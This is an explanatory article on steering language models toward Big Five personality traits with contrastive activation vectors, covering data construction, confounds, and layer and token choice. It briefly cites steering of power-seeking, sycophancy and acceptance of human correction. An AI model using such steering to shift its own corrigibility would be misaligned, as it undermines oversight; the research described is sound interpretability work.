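# Steering language model behaviour with contrastive directions for personality traits

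## Personality traits and directions inside a language model

Personality steering changes how a language model comes across in its writing, for example making it seem more outgoing or more anxious, without retraining it or giving it written instructions. Researchers run the model on pairs of texts from opposite ends of a trait and calculate the average difference between the internal values it computes for each end. Adding this difference to the model's internal values while it writes should push the text towards one end of the trait, and subtracting it should push the text towards the other. The tools come from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, and the traits come from personality psychology, mostly the Big Five scheme.

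### Layers, activations and directions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling program picks one and appends it to the text, then the process repeats. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process text through a few dozen layers in sequence. Each token enters the first layer as a list of numbers. Every layer computes a change to each token's list, based on that list and those of earlier tokens, and adds the change to the list. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

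This running list, one per token, is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and token are called activations. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, worked partly on GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model whose lists each hold 1,600 numbers. Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky (2024), in *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering*, searched for traits in Meta's Llama 3 8B, whose lists each hold 4,096.

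Two numbers fix a point on a map. In the same way, 4,096 numbers fix a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where arrows behave much as they do on paper. A direction is an arrow in this space. Subtracting the point a model reaches after a reserved sentence from the point it reaches after an exuberant sentence on the same subject gives an arrow from reserved to exuberant. This arrow would be useless if it were different for every pair of sentences, but the field's working hypothesis is that for many concepts it is roughly the same, so one arrow can represent the concept wherever it appears.

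There is a fair amount of evidence that language models encode concepts as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the concepts for which researchers have found such directions. The idea is older than chatbots: Turner and colleagues point to image generators in which a shift along one direction produces a smile. However, Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, accept that models encode some things in other ways, and say that they use directions because these are simple and easy to adopt.

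A researcher can use a direction to read or to steer. Reading means measuring how far an activation lies along the direction, which gives a score for the trait. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations. A direction that works for reading may not work for steering, since a model's activations may reflect the personality in a text without that direction affecting which words the model produces next.

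### What steering towards extraversion looks like

Steering works because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If someone adds a vector at layer 14, layer 15 receives the sum, with nothing to separate the extra numbers from those that earlier layers wrote. The model's weights, the billions of fixed numbers that training produced, do not change, so the original behaviour returns when the vector is no longer added. The vector is multiplied by a number called the steering coefficient, whose sign determines which end of the trait the model is steered towards and whose size determines how strongly.

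In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) asked an open model with eight billion weights the same question with and without steering: how would it behave in a certain situation (a playful one, to judge from the replies)? Without steering, the model answered that it would join in "with enthusiasm and a positive attitude". With an extraversion vector at a coefficient of +5, it described itself as "full of energy and enthusiasm" and as livening up any place it went to. At −5, it said it would be "kind and respectful" and added only that it would still enjoy itself.

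The tone does shift, but rather modestly, although Zhang and colleagues present this case as one of strong steering. The reply at −5 sounds polite but hardly introverted. At −2.5 the model offered to share a joke or a riddle, which is, if anything, livelier than one would expect from a step towards introversion.

### The Big Five

Psychologists began the work that led to the Big Five by collecting words from dictionaries. According to the lexical hypothesis, the differences between people that matter most in daily life end up as words, so a dictionary should contain most of the personality traits worth studying. *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) traces this history. In 1936, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected almost 18,000 terms for telling one person's behaviour from another's, a list that Allport called "a semantic nightmare".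 Raymond Cattell reduced the 4,500 terms that named traits to 35 variables, largely because the statistical methods of the 1940s could not handle more.

In factor analysis, a researcher has many people rate themselves or each other on many words, then looks for a small number of underlying dimensions that explain which ratings rise and fall together. If people who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves assertive and energetic, one factor can stand in for all three words. Cattell thought he had found twelve factors, but others who reanalysed his data could not confirm them. In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal analysed eight samples and found "five relatively strong and recurrent factors" and nothing else of consequence. Lewis Goldberg later named these the Big Five because each factor is broad enough to sum up many narrower traits.

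The results so far all rested on Cattell's 35 variables. In 1990, Goldberg checked whether the five factors depended on that set by using an inventory of 1,710 adjectives. The same five factors emerged first, and they were almost unchanged when he extracted more than five. They also replicate fairly well in other languages, although the fifth is the least consistent. In Dutch, it leaned towards unconventionality and rebelliousness rather than intellect and imagination, as in English.

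Each of the five traits is a scale with two poles. The NEO-PI-R, a questionnaire by Paul Costa and Robert McCrae, divides each trait into six facets, 30 in total.

| Trait | High pole | Low pole | Facets in the NEO-PI-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | imaginative, drawn to abstract ideas | conventional, bored by abstract ideas | fantasy, aesthetics, feelings, actions, ideas, values |
| Conscientiousness | orderly, responsible, dependable | messy, inclined to shirk duties | competence, order, dutifulness, achievement striving, self-discipline, deliberation |
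| Extraversion | talkative, assertive, energetic | quiet, happy in the background | warmth, gregariousness, assertiveness, activity, excitement seeking, positive emotions |
| Agreeableness | good-natured, cooperative, trustful | unconcerned about others, insulting | trust, straightforwardness, altruism, compliance, modesty, tender-mindedness |
| Neuroticism | anxious, moody, easily upset | calm, relaxed | anxiety, angry hostility, depression, self-consciousness, impulsiveness, vulnerability |

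Some studies, including one by Frising and Balcells, measure emotional stability instead of neuroticism. This is the same dimension reversed, so a positive coefficient can mean "calmer" in one paper and "more anxious" in another.

Psychologists measure the traits with short statements. A common source is the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection that includes a 50-item test with ten statements per trait. The IPIP instructions ask people to describe themselves as they are now, not as they wish to be, by choosing one of five answers from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". These answers are scored from 1 to 5 for a statement at the high pole of a trait, such as "I am the life of the party", and from 5 to 1 for a statement at the low pole, such as "I don't talk a lot". The score for each trait is the sum over its ten statements and lies between 10 and 50.

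Reverse scoring guards against people who agree with everything, but how well it works depends on the mix of items. Five of the ten extraversion statements are reverse-scored, so someone who answers "very accurate" to all of them gets 25 + 5 = 30, the midpoint of the scale. Eight of the ten emotional stability statements are reverse-scored, so the same person gets 10 + 8 = 18. A steering vector that only made a model agree with every statement would therefore make it look average on extraversion and distinctly neurotic.

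### Why opposites help

The method subtracts one set of activations from another, so it needs a contrast for each trait or topic, which can be hard to choose. Turner and colleagues built a vector that made a model talk about weddings by subtracting the activations on a blank input, since a wedding has no obvious opposite. Allbert and colleagues contrasted each trait with neutral prompts. This produced separate vectors for "introverted" and "extroverted", which are not guaranteed to point in opposite directions.

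Psychologists have spent decades describing both poles of each Big Five trait, including through reverse-scored questionnaire items, and Zhang and colleagues chose personality as their test case partly for this reason. A writer can describe an extravert and an introvert in the same situation and in nearly the same sentence, so topic and grammar largely cancel in the subtraction. The negative of an extraversion direction should also correspond to introversion, whereas a topic such as weddings has no clear opposite. This assumes that the model represents the two poles as opposites, which a questionnaire that puts them on one scale does not guarantee.

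### Between prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting and fine-tuning are older ways than steering to give a model a personality. Prompting changes the input text, for example by adding "you are outgoing and talkative". Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on examples of the desired style. Steering changes the activations during generation and leaves the prompt and weights as they are. Frising and Balcells place the three on a spectrum from training, which is robust but resource-intensive, to prompting, which needs few resources but is brittle. They hoped steering would fall somewhere in between.

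Computing a steering vector is usually faster than fine-tuning a model. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, needed ten minutes on two graphics processors to fine-tune a seven-billion-weight model on 1,000 examples, but less than five minutes on one processor to compute a steering vector. Computing a vector only requires running the model forwards, whereas training also requires a backward pass to work out how each weight should change. Finding a layer and coefficient that work can take much longer. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, put an exhaustive search at around ten GPU-hours per trait. Unlike prompting, steering also requires access to the model's activations, which ordinary users of closed commercial models don't have.

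Prompting can also change a model's personality scores substantially. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) used prompts alone to set each Big Five trait to one of nine levels. Prompts that pushed all five traits to an extreme at once gave less control in every model tested than prompts for a single trait, but in the two best models they still shifted each trait by at least 2.5 points on average. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, report a similar effect for steering. In Llama 3 8B, their extraversion vector moved the score from 2.7 to 4.5 in one direction and to 1.5 in the other, on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average gap between high and low across the five traits was 2.64. They compare this with 2.6 for prompting and 2.7 and 2.9 for two kinds of fine-tuning. Those three figures come from an earlier study that used a different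 scoring method, so the comparison supports the conclusion that steering is about as strong as the other methods, but not a finer ranking.

Prompting and steering can also work together. Panickssery and colleagues tested whether a larger Llama 2 model would pick answers that accept correction by humans. The average probability of such answers was 0.57 with no intervention, 0.79 with a suitable system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), and 0.93 with both the prompt and a steering vector. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the score fell slightly, from 0.67 with the prompt alone to 0.63 with both.

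### From "Love" minus "Hate" to the Big Five

The method took its present form in 2023. Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts. They subtracted a model's activations on "Hate" from those on "Love" and added the result while the model continued the phrase "I hate you because". The model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Two months later, in *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) argued more broadly for studying patterns of activity across many neurons, both to monitor a model and to control it. Their examples included honesty, emotion and power-seeking. A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, and Panickssery and colleagues reported that activation addition did not work consistently across behaviours. Their method, contrastive activation addition, averages the difference over hundreds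 of pairs, and most later personality work builds on it.

Allbert and colleagues applied the approach to personality in late 2024, using 179 trait words. Their "shy" model answered a question about business strategy with stammering and nervous laughter, which is closer to a caricature than to a trait. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which, as Zeng and colleagues describe them, start from a plain-language description of a trait. They were first demonstrated on faults such as sycophancy and hallucination. Soon afterwards, Bhandari and colleagues steered all of the Big Five traits in five models, and Frising and Balcells derived Big Five directions from the questionnaire answers that a model gave on behalf of 406 fictional characters. *PERSONA* (2026) adds and combines trait vectors, while *Facet-Level Persona Control by Trait-Activated Routing with Contrastive SAE* (2026)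 works at the level of the 30 facets. Zeng and colleagues (2026) mapped 53 traits, including the Big Five, in two models. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) uses a different theory of personality and looks for directions that represent several functions jointly. The results do not all agree. Bhandari and colleagues found wide gaps between high and low steering on nearly every trait, whereas Frising and Balcells's directions worked well for detecting personality and shifted questionnaire answers but had little visible effect on open-ended writing.

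## Writing the contrastive data

A steering vector picks up whatever differs consistently between the two sides of the data, including things the researcher never meant to contrast. The difference in activations within one pair of texts has, roughly, three parts:

d = t + c + e

Here t comes from the trait, c from anything else that differs in the same way in every pair, and e from chance differences in that particular pair. Averaging over 500 pairs shrinks e by a factor of about 22 (the square root of 500) but doesn't change c. If the extraverted texts are always longer than the introverted ones, writing ten times as many pairs won't remove the effect of length from the average.

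*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of deliberately corrupting sets of 800 contrastive pairs for behaviours such as power-seeking. Replacing up to 40% of the data with random strings had little effect on steering. Swapping the high and low texts clearly harmed steering once more than about 20% of the pairs were swapped, mainly because it shortened the vector. Each swapped pair cancels a correct one, so at 20% the average should keep about 60% of its length and point in much the same direction. A larger steering coefficient can make up for the lost length. Replacing pairs with examples of a different behaviour was worse, because it turned the vector towards that behaviour, so steering strengthened it too.

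In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately confounded concepts with topics. They computed vectors for ten concepts from examples, about 90% of which came from a single group of topics. The steering score was 0.306 on a scale of 0 to 2, 46% lower than the 0.565 obtained with a natural mix of topics. The cosine similarity between the vector and the topic's own direction (0 for unrelated directions, 1 for identical ones) reached 0.849, which means the topic direction accounted for nearly three quarters of the vector's squared length. When they removed that component, the score recovered to 0.583.

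*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that when the activation differences from individual pairs point in similar directions, the average settles after fewer samples and steering tends to work better. But a confound present in every pair also makes the differences agree. Agreement therefore shows only that the dataset contains a consistent contrast, and someone still has to read the texts to find out what that contrast is.

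### Matched reactions to one situation

The simplest protection is to use the same situation on both sides of a pair, so that it cancels in the subtraction. Zhang and colleagues started from 100 categories of everyday situations in an existing research collection. They used a large language model, Qwen3-235B, to propose which Big Five traits each category could bring out. This gave 50 categories for conscientiousness but only 19 for openness, so the openness pairs cover a much narrower range of situations.

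Three experts who knew the inventory well then independently chose the facet that each situation best illustrated, and a situation stayed in only if at least two of them agreed. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.93 for openness, 0.82 for extraversion, 0.78 for neuroticism, 0.61 for conscientiousness and 0.60 for agreeableness. The experts found it harder to say which facet a situation tests for conscientiousness and agreeableness than for the other traits.

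Finally, the model expanded each category into specific scenarios and wrote a high and a low reaction to each, giving 500 pairs per trait and 2,500 in all. Every reaction is a sentence with two clauses. The first describes the situation and must be the same in both reactions of a pair, and the second gives a first-person response. The kappa figures cover only the situations, which the experts labelled before the model wrote these sentences, so they don't measure how clean the sentences are.

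One pair for tender-mindedness, a facet of agreeableness, goes roughly like this, with the differences in bold:

- High: After a break-up, a person may want to hear that they will love again, **so I comfort them warmly and give them hope**.
- Low: After a break-up, a person may want to hear that they will love again, **but I stick to the facts and leave feelings aside**.

A lot cancels here because the situation and grammar match, and in the original wording both second clauses are 12 words long. But the two versions still differ in more than agreeableness. The high version is full of warm, hopeful words, and its "so" makes the reaction an answer to the person's need, while the "but" in the low version makes it a refusal.

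Zhang and colleagues tested whether their results depended on surface wording by having another Qwen model paraphrase every pair. For each trait, they chose one feature, which is one of the components into which a sparse autoencoder breaks down activations, and counted how many of the 500 high and 500 low sentences activated it. To pass, the two counts had to differ by more than 80, and the feature had to be active in more than 20% of the sentences in at least one set.

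| Trait | High sentences | Low sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 349 | 20 | 329 |
| Extraversion | 446 | 148 | 298 |
| Agreeableness | 224 | 64 | 160 |
| Neuroticism | 252 | 101 | 151 |
| Openness | 208 | 113 | 95 |

All five features passed, although openness only just did. This is decent evidence that the features don't depend on a few particular words. We can't learn much from it about anything the paraphrases left unchanged, and the instructions required them to keep the meaning and the pole. In the paraphrased break-up pair, for example, the high reaction still begins with "so" and the low one with "but", and one person is still kind while the other is cold.

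Zhang and colleagues also list the tokens on which each feature is most active in the high sentences. For agreeableness, these include "gently", "offer" and "empathy". "So" is not among the twenty most common, which suggests that this feature, at least, isn't responding to the conjunction. The conscientiousness feature is active almost entirely on full stops. Since the low sentences also end in full stops, its activity must depend on the preceding text, but it could be responding to diligence, good behaviour in general, or an earnest tone.

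*Facet-Level Persona Control*, by Tang and colleagues, controlled the sentences much more tightly. For each of the 30 facets, they took typical behaviours from the NEO inventory's definitions and questionnaire items and placed them in brief scenarios from study, work, daily life and leisure. A GPT-5-class model wrote a first-person sentence of at most 18 simple words for the high pole, then changed as little as possible to reverse the behaviour for the low pole. This produced 250 high and 250 low sentences per facet, 15,000 in all.

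A second language model checked that every sentence expressed the right facet, showed a clear pole and used simple language. Ten psychology graduate students applied the same criteria to 50 random sentences per facet, 1,500 in all, or a tenth of the corpus. Tang and colleagues revised or regenerated the sentences that either check flagged. They then trained a classifier to identify a sentence's facet. On sentences it had not seen, it reached a macro-F1 of 78.4%, the average across the 30 facets of a score that penalises both missed sentences and false alarms. Only 6.2% of its mistakes confused facets of different Big Five traits. Random mistakes would do so about 83% of the time, because 24 of the 29 possible wrong answers belong to other traits.

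Those are good results for telling facets apart, but a classifier that only picks one of 30 facets doesn't have to distinguish high from low. If every low sentence in the corpus were also rude, the classifier's score might not change, and the steering vectors would include the rudeness. The criteria for the human check didn't cover this either. Minimal editing also has a drawback, because the quickest way to reverse "I speak up in meetings" is "I don't speak up in meetings", and a corpus with many such pairs would partly contrast assertion with denial.

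### Answers and dialogues

Other researchers have the model they want to steer write both sides. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses five pairs of opposed system prompts for each trait and collects the model's answers to the same 20 questions under each prompt. A language model acting as judge scores every answer out of 100 for how well it shows the trait and for coherence, and answers below 50 on either are discarded. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses nearly the same method for 240 traits, such as "dramatic" and "acerbic", with 2,400 answers per side for each trait. It drops traits for which too few prompt pairs produced a gap of 50 points or more. Both papers take the procedure from Chen and colleagues' work on persona vectors.

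This method takes little effort, works for any trait that one can describe, and produces text in the model's own voice. However, it doesn't control how else the two answers differ. The shared question keeps the topic the same, but one answer may be a chatty paragraph and the other a numbered list. The judge only checks that the trait is present, so it doesn't reject answers for these other differences. If the filter removes one answer and keeps its partner, the two sets of answers no longer cover the same questions.

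A third source of data is labelled dialogue. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) built *BIG5-CHAT* to reflect how people express personality, rather than a model's idea of an extravert. They started with 846,304 Facebook posts and the Big Five scores of the people who wrote them, labelling the top third of scores on each trait "high" and the bottom third "low". They fine-tuned small Llama models to continue posts in the style of either group. Then, as a much larger Llama model wrote replies in 10,000 social scenarios, they added a small model's scores for each possible next token, at half weight, to the larger model's scores. Each scenario has a high and a low reply for each of the five traits, which makes 100,000 replies.

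Two graduate students compared 200 of these replies with replies from the large model given a plain personality prompt. They judged the BIG5-CHAT reply more expressive of the trait in 50% of cases and less expressive in 10%, with similar figures for realism. Li and colleagues also trained a classifier on the Facebook posts and applied it to new posts by their small models. Its predictions matched the intended trait level for 80% of these posts, against 59% for posts that GPT-4o-mini completed from the same opening words. The gap narrowed to 80% against 79% when GPT-4o-mini wrote whole posts on a given topic. The human data therefore helped, though perhaps less than the gap between 80% and 59% suggests.

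BIG5-CHAT was meant for fine-tuning, but it has become a standard source of trait directions. Bhandari and colleagues computed theirs from 5,000 high and 5,000 low replies per trait, and Xenos and colleagues also used it for their Big Five vectors. Frising and Balcells used fictional characters with trait scores instead of opposed texts.

### Length and wording

Length is the easiest confound to check. Zhang and colleagues print one pair for each of the five traits, including the break-up pair, and the second clauses in each pair differ in length by at most one word. Tang and colleagues apply their 18-word limit to both sides of their corpus. Opposed prompts can control length much less well. In the extraversion example from *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), the high prompt describes an outgoing, energetic person and specifies a lively, sociable tone. The low prompt describes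 a reserved, introspective person and specifies a "calm and concise manner", so only the low prompt includes an instruction to be brief. This method takes the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so the vector may partly encode the presence of that instruction.

In BIG5-CHAT, the extraverted replies average 57.3 tokens and the introverted ones 51.0. Openness shows a similar gap, 57.2 against 51.6. High- and low-conscientiousness replies are almost equal in total length, but the high ones average 4.4 sentences and the low ones 5.3, a gap nearly as large as the typical spread within either group. Li and colleagues regard most of these differences as minor and argue that the extra length for extraversion is correct because extraverts talk more.

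Talkativeness is part of the definition of extraversion, so forcing responses to equal length removes some of the trait along with the confound. Someone building a convincing extraverted chatbot should probably leave the length difference in. But a test of whether the model represents extraversion as such should remove it, because otherwise a vector that merely delays the end of the reply would look like a partial success. The case for leaving it in is weaker for conscientiousness, since nothing in the definition requires longer sentences.

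Wording includes register, task and audience. *BIG5-CHAT* prints ten replies to one remark, in which a friend named Sharif says he is glad to have helped and asks how the other person is feeling now. The low-conscientiousness reply trails off, uses "yeah" and "wanna", and suggests a drink. The high-conscientiousness reply is in full, tidy sentences. A vector from such data would capture a good deal of plain informality.

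A cruder error is also possible, where the two sides of a pair differ in much more than the trait. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) lists an example for formality in which one side is a request to draft a professional email about quarterly results, and the other is a request to text a friend about how the quarter went. The subject is roughly the same, but the medium, the reader and the reader's relationship to the writer all change. The resulting vector might well make text more formal, but it might equally represent "email", and the data could not show which.

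### Traits that leak into each other

The ten replies to Sharif also show how hard it is to vary one trait at a time. The low-openness speaker wants to "just move on and forget about it", and the low-conscientiousness speaker, who is meant to show a different trait, wants to "just forget about it and move on". The introverted speaker feels drained and is afraid of being "a burden", which sounds more like neuroticism than introversion. The speaker low in neuroticism thanks a true friend and suggests coffee, which is agreeable and rather sociable.

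This remark is only one of 100,000 replies, but Li and colleagues picked it to illustrate the dataset, and there is reason to expect the same elsewhere because Big Five scores correlate in real people. Splitting Facebook users into high and low on one trait also splits them, to some extent, on the others. Li and colleagues count it as a success that models trained on their data show correlations between traits closer to the human ones. That is a success if the goal is to imitate people, but the same correlations contaminate the data for anyone who wants five independent controls.

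Someone writing synthetic pairs should be able to avoid this problem by holding the other traits fixed, but only if they notice it. The introversion prompt in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* includes "calm", which belongs to low neuroticism. In the pairs of Zhang and colleagues, the disagreeable person focuses on "practical realities" after the break-up, and the emotionally stable person focuses on "practical solutions" in a traffic jam. If the whole dataset follows that pattern, the low ends of agreeableness and neuroticism will both include practicality, and the two directions will overlap for a reason that has little to do with either trait.

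### Good and bad behaviour

The most serious confound is that one pole of each trait is usually the nicer one. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) note in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* that people generally approve of high openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and of low neuroticism. The other four pairs that Zhang and colleagues print, again reworded, show how this preference enters the data.

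| Trait (facet) | Situation | High reaction | Low reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness (dutifulness) | The boss needs a project finished today | Plans the work carefully and meets the deadline | Puts it off and shrugs at the deadline |
| Extraversion (activity) | Karaoke with friends | Picks lively songs and gets others to join in | Watches, and sings a few songs at an easy pace |
| Neuroticism (depression) | A traffic jam before an important meeting | Despairs that anything will ever go right | Stays positive and looks for a way round the problem |
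| Openness (ideas) | Developing new technology products | Loves brainstorming and unfamiliar concepts | Prefers proven methods to abstract debate |

Both people at the karaoke night are good company, and a firm could use both of the product developers. In the other three examples, a direction for "better versus worse" would separate the two sides about as well as the trait would. The low-conscientiousness reaction is plainly bad conduct towards someone who is relying on the speaker, so subtracting it from the high reaction gives a direction that combines conscientiousness with a large component of general good behaviour. The break-up pair contrasts kindness with unkindness, and the traffic pair contrasts a miserable state with a cheerful one.

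Emotional tone is part of the same problem, but it is harder to object to because some traits are partly emotional. Neuroticism is largely a tendency towards negative emotion, so neuroticism pairs have to include some of it. The high-extraversion sentences, however, are full of words such as "joy", "enthusiasm" and "excitement". Positive emotions are only one of the six facets of extraversion, and if they appear in the pairs for all six, the vector will mostly represent cheerfulness.

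If each of the five datasets contrasts good with bad, the five directions share a good-versus-bad component, with its sign reversed for neuroticism. Steering on one trait would then shift the others even if the model represented the traits separately. Chat models may be especially prone to this because their developers train them to be helpful and inoffensive, and the disliked end of nearly every trait departs from that.

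Psychologists have the same trouble with questionnaires and have had some success reducing it. In *Social desirability in personality inventories*, Bäckström and Björklund (2013) asked 88 undergraduates to rewrite Big Five items so that neither answer was obviously better. The new items were less open to flattering self-description, and the inventory kept its reliability and, essentially, its five factors. In *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales*, Bäckström and Björklund (2020) found that such neutral scales gave little support for the broader factors that appear to link the Big Five in standard inventories. Some of the apparent connection between human traits therefore seems to come from how flattering the questions are.

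Okada and colleagues tried a different remedy on language models. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of 98 questionnaire statements from 1 to 9, then built 30 pairs of statements whose ratings differed by at most 0.18. Models had to choose which statement in each pair fit them better, so they couldn't simply pick the more flattering one. Across nine models, instructions to make the best possible impression distorted these choices much less than ordinary questionnaire ratings, and the choices still largely matched the personalities the models had been assigned. But each pair combines statements about two different traits, whereas steering data needs the two ends of one trait, so Bäckström and Björklund's rewriting method is closer to what steering requires.

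Scenarios in which both reactions are sensible are easy to write for facets such as activity or ideas, but harder for dutifulness. Dutifulness means keeping one's obligations, and it is difficult to describe someone who doesn't keep them without describing someone who lets people down. One could have both people finish a project on time, one by following a plan and the other by doing the parts in whatever order appeals. That pair is fair to both people, but it contrasts them on order, which is a different facet of conscientiousness.

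## Computing a direction from the contrast

Once the pairs are ready, a researcher runs the model on every text, records the activations at one layer, and takes the average difference between the two sides:

v = (1/N) × Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

N is the number of pairs, hᵢ⁺ is the list of values for the high text in pair i, and hᵢ⁻ is the list for the low text. Σ means adding up the differences over all pairs. Subtraction and averaging happen separately for each coordinate, so if a model's lists hold 4,096 numbers, the result is also a list of 4,096 numbers. CAA uses this vector.

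Allbert and colleagues suggest that averaging the paired differences might capture more nuance than subtracting the average of the low texts from the average of the high texts, but the two formulas are algebraically identical when both sides have the same number of texts. Zeng and colleagues use the second formula, which also works when a filter has left more texts on one side. Pairing is still worthwhile because it keeps the situations on the two sides alike and lets the researcher check whether the individual differences are consistent.

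### A worked example in three dimensions

Imagine a model with only three values per token. The first rises with extraversion, the second with sentence length, and the third depends on the topic. Two contrastive pairs give these activations:

| Text | Trait | Length | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, high | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Pair 1, low | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pair 2, high | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Pair 2, low | 0 | 2 | 0 |

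The high texts average (2.5, 2.5, 0.5) and the low texts (0.5, 1.5, 0.5), so v = (2, 1, 0). Topic cancels because both texts in a pair share it, but length remains because the high text is longer in both pairs. The difference within each pair is also (2, 1, 0), so comparing the pairs does not reveal that length is confounded with extraversion. If later layers use the second value to determine when the text ends, adding v will make the text longer as well as more extraverted.

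Researchers often normalise the vector by dividing it by its length. Here the length is √(2² + 1² + 0²) ≈ 2.24, and the result is (0.89, 0.45, 0). Normalising doesn't change the direction, so sentence length still accounts for a fifth of the vector's squared length. A given steering coefficient now moves the activations equally far for every trait, but the vector no longer shows how far apart the two poles were.

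Normalising does not make coefficients comparable between models, because their activations can differ greatly in scale. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), Sadeghi and Becker found that the average variance per coordinate, among texts of the same class, was about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. A push large enough to overwhelm the Llama model would be imperceptible in the Gemma model. Sadeghi and Becker therefore set the size of the push as a fraction of the activation's length. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) takes a similar approach, scaling its vectors by the typical length of activations at the chosen layer.

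There is also a mathematical argument for the mean difference. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that if one vector is added to every low activation, the mean difference minimises the average squared distance between the results and their high partners. In the example, adding (2, 1, 0) moves each low text's activation exactly onto that of its high partner. This also transfers the difference in length, because the theorem concerns distances between activations and does not separate the trait from other differences.

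### Which token

The formula takes one list of values per text, but the model produces one per token. Each list depends only on the text up to its token, so only the last one can reflect the entire text. Bhandari and colleagues therefore use the last token's list for each BIG5-CHAT text.

Panickssery and colleagues write each pair as a multiple-choice question followed by an answer letter, A or B, and record the activations at that letter. The two sides differ in a single token, which removes almost all differences in length and style. But this introduces a confound, because the activations always differ by letter too. If the answer showing the behaviour were usually A, part of the vector would represent the letter A.

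Other researchers average over every token of the response. *Tracing Persona Vectors* and Zeng and colleagues both do this, and the reason *SYNC* (2026) gives is that a persona shows in the whole response rather than in any single token. The last token of a reply is often a full stop. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) compared averaging with using the last token for vectors that represent a language, such as French, and found that averaging worked better. It attributes the difference to the last token's sensitivity to punctuation and position. This seems likely to apply to personality too, although a trait, unlike a language, is not visible in every word.

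A third option is the last token of the prompt, which keeps the style of the reply out of the vector, but the vector can still reflect the wording of the instruction.

These choices can decide whether steering works at all. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, computed directions for 512 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B by contrasting prompts that began with an instruction, such as to play someone afraid of marriage, with prompts that had no such instruction. They compared the last four tokens of the prompt, which are fixed formatting that introduces the model's reply. All four come after the same text, yet the results differed widely:

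| Token | Personas steered | Fears steered | Moods steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker opening the reply's header | 46.4% | 74.5% | 72.5% |
| The word "assistant" | 24.7% | 9.3% | 78.8% |
| Marker closing the header | 62.5% | 10.3% | 99.0% |
| Line break | 33.4% | 12.1% | 96.9% |

No single token was best for everything. Davarmanesh and colleagues then let the choice vary by layer, using the token that attended most to the instruction at each one. This raised the average success rate across all five groups of concepts from 49.3% with the closing marker to 78.2%. These figures come from a more elaborate method than the mean difference, but they saw a similar pattern with the mean difference. So if a vector from one token fails to steer a trait, that is only weak evidence that the model has no direction for it.

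### Which layer, and in which units

Early layers mostly contain information about the words themselves. In Panickssery and colleagues' plots of activations, the texts only began to separate by behaviour about a third of the way through the model, often suddenly. For refusal in Llama 2 7B, the two groups were still mixed at layer 9 but clearly separate at layer 10. Steering worked best around layer 13 of 32 in that model, and at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B version. Allbert and colleagues chose layer 18 of Llama 3 8B after observing that it affected personality most.

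Bhandari and colleagues compute a direction at each candidate layer rather than choosing one layer at this stage. They then average the directions, giving more weight to the layers where high and low texts separate best. This assumes that a coordinate means roughly the same thing at different depths, which is plausible because every layer adds its output to the same running list of numbers, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

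They also standardise the activations first, by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise, a few coordinates with very large values could dominate the result. The high and low texts must share the same mean and standard deviation for each coordinate, because standardising each set separately would make both averages zero and leave no difference between them.

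Standardising changes the direction, sometimes for the worse. In the three-dimensional example, the standard deviations are 1.12 for the trait and 0.71 for length, so the difference becomes (1.79, 1.41, 0). The length component now makes up 38% of the vector's squared norm instead of 20%, because length varied less than the trait across the four texts. Multiplying each component by its standard deviation recovers the mean difference, (2, 1, 0). Without that step, adding the vector to the residual stream steers in a different direction from the mean difference.

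### Regression on the scores of fictional characters

Contrastive pairs divide texts into high and low on a trait, but traits vary by degree, and Frising and Balcells wanted to use the whole scale. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer the 50-item IPIP questionnaire as each of their 406 fictional characters and briefly explain each answer. As the gangster Tony Soprano, the model disagreed with "I feel little concern for others" and mentioned loyalty to family and friends. As Logan Roy, the tycoon in *Succession*, it strongly agreed.

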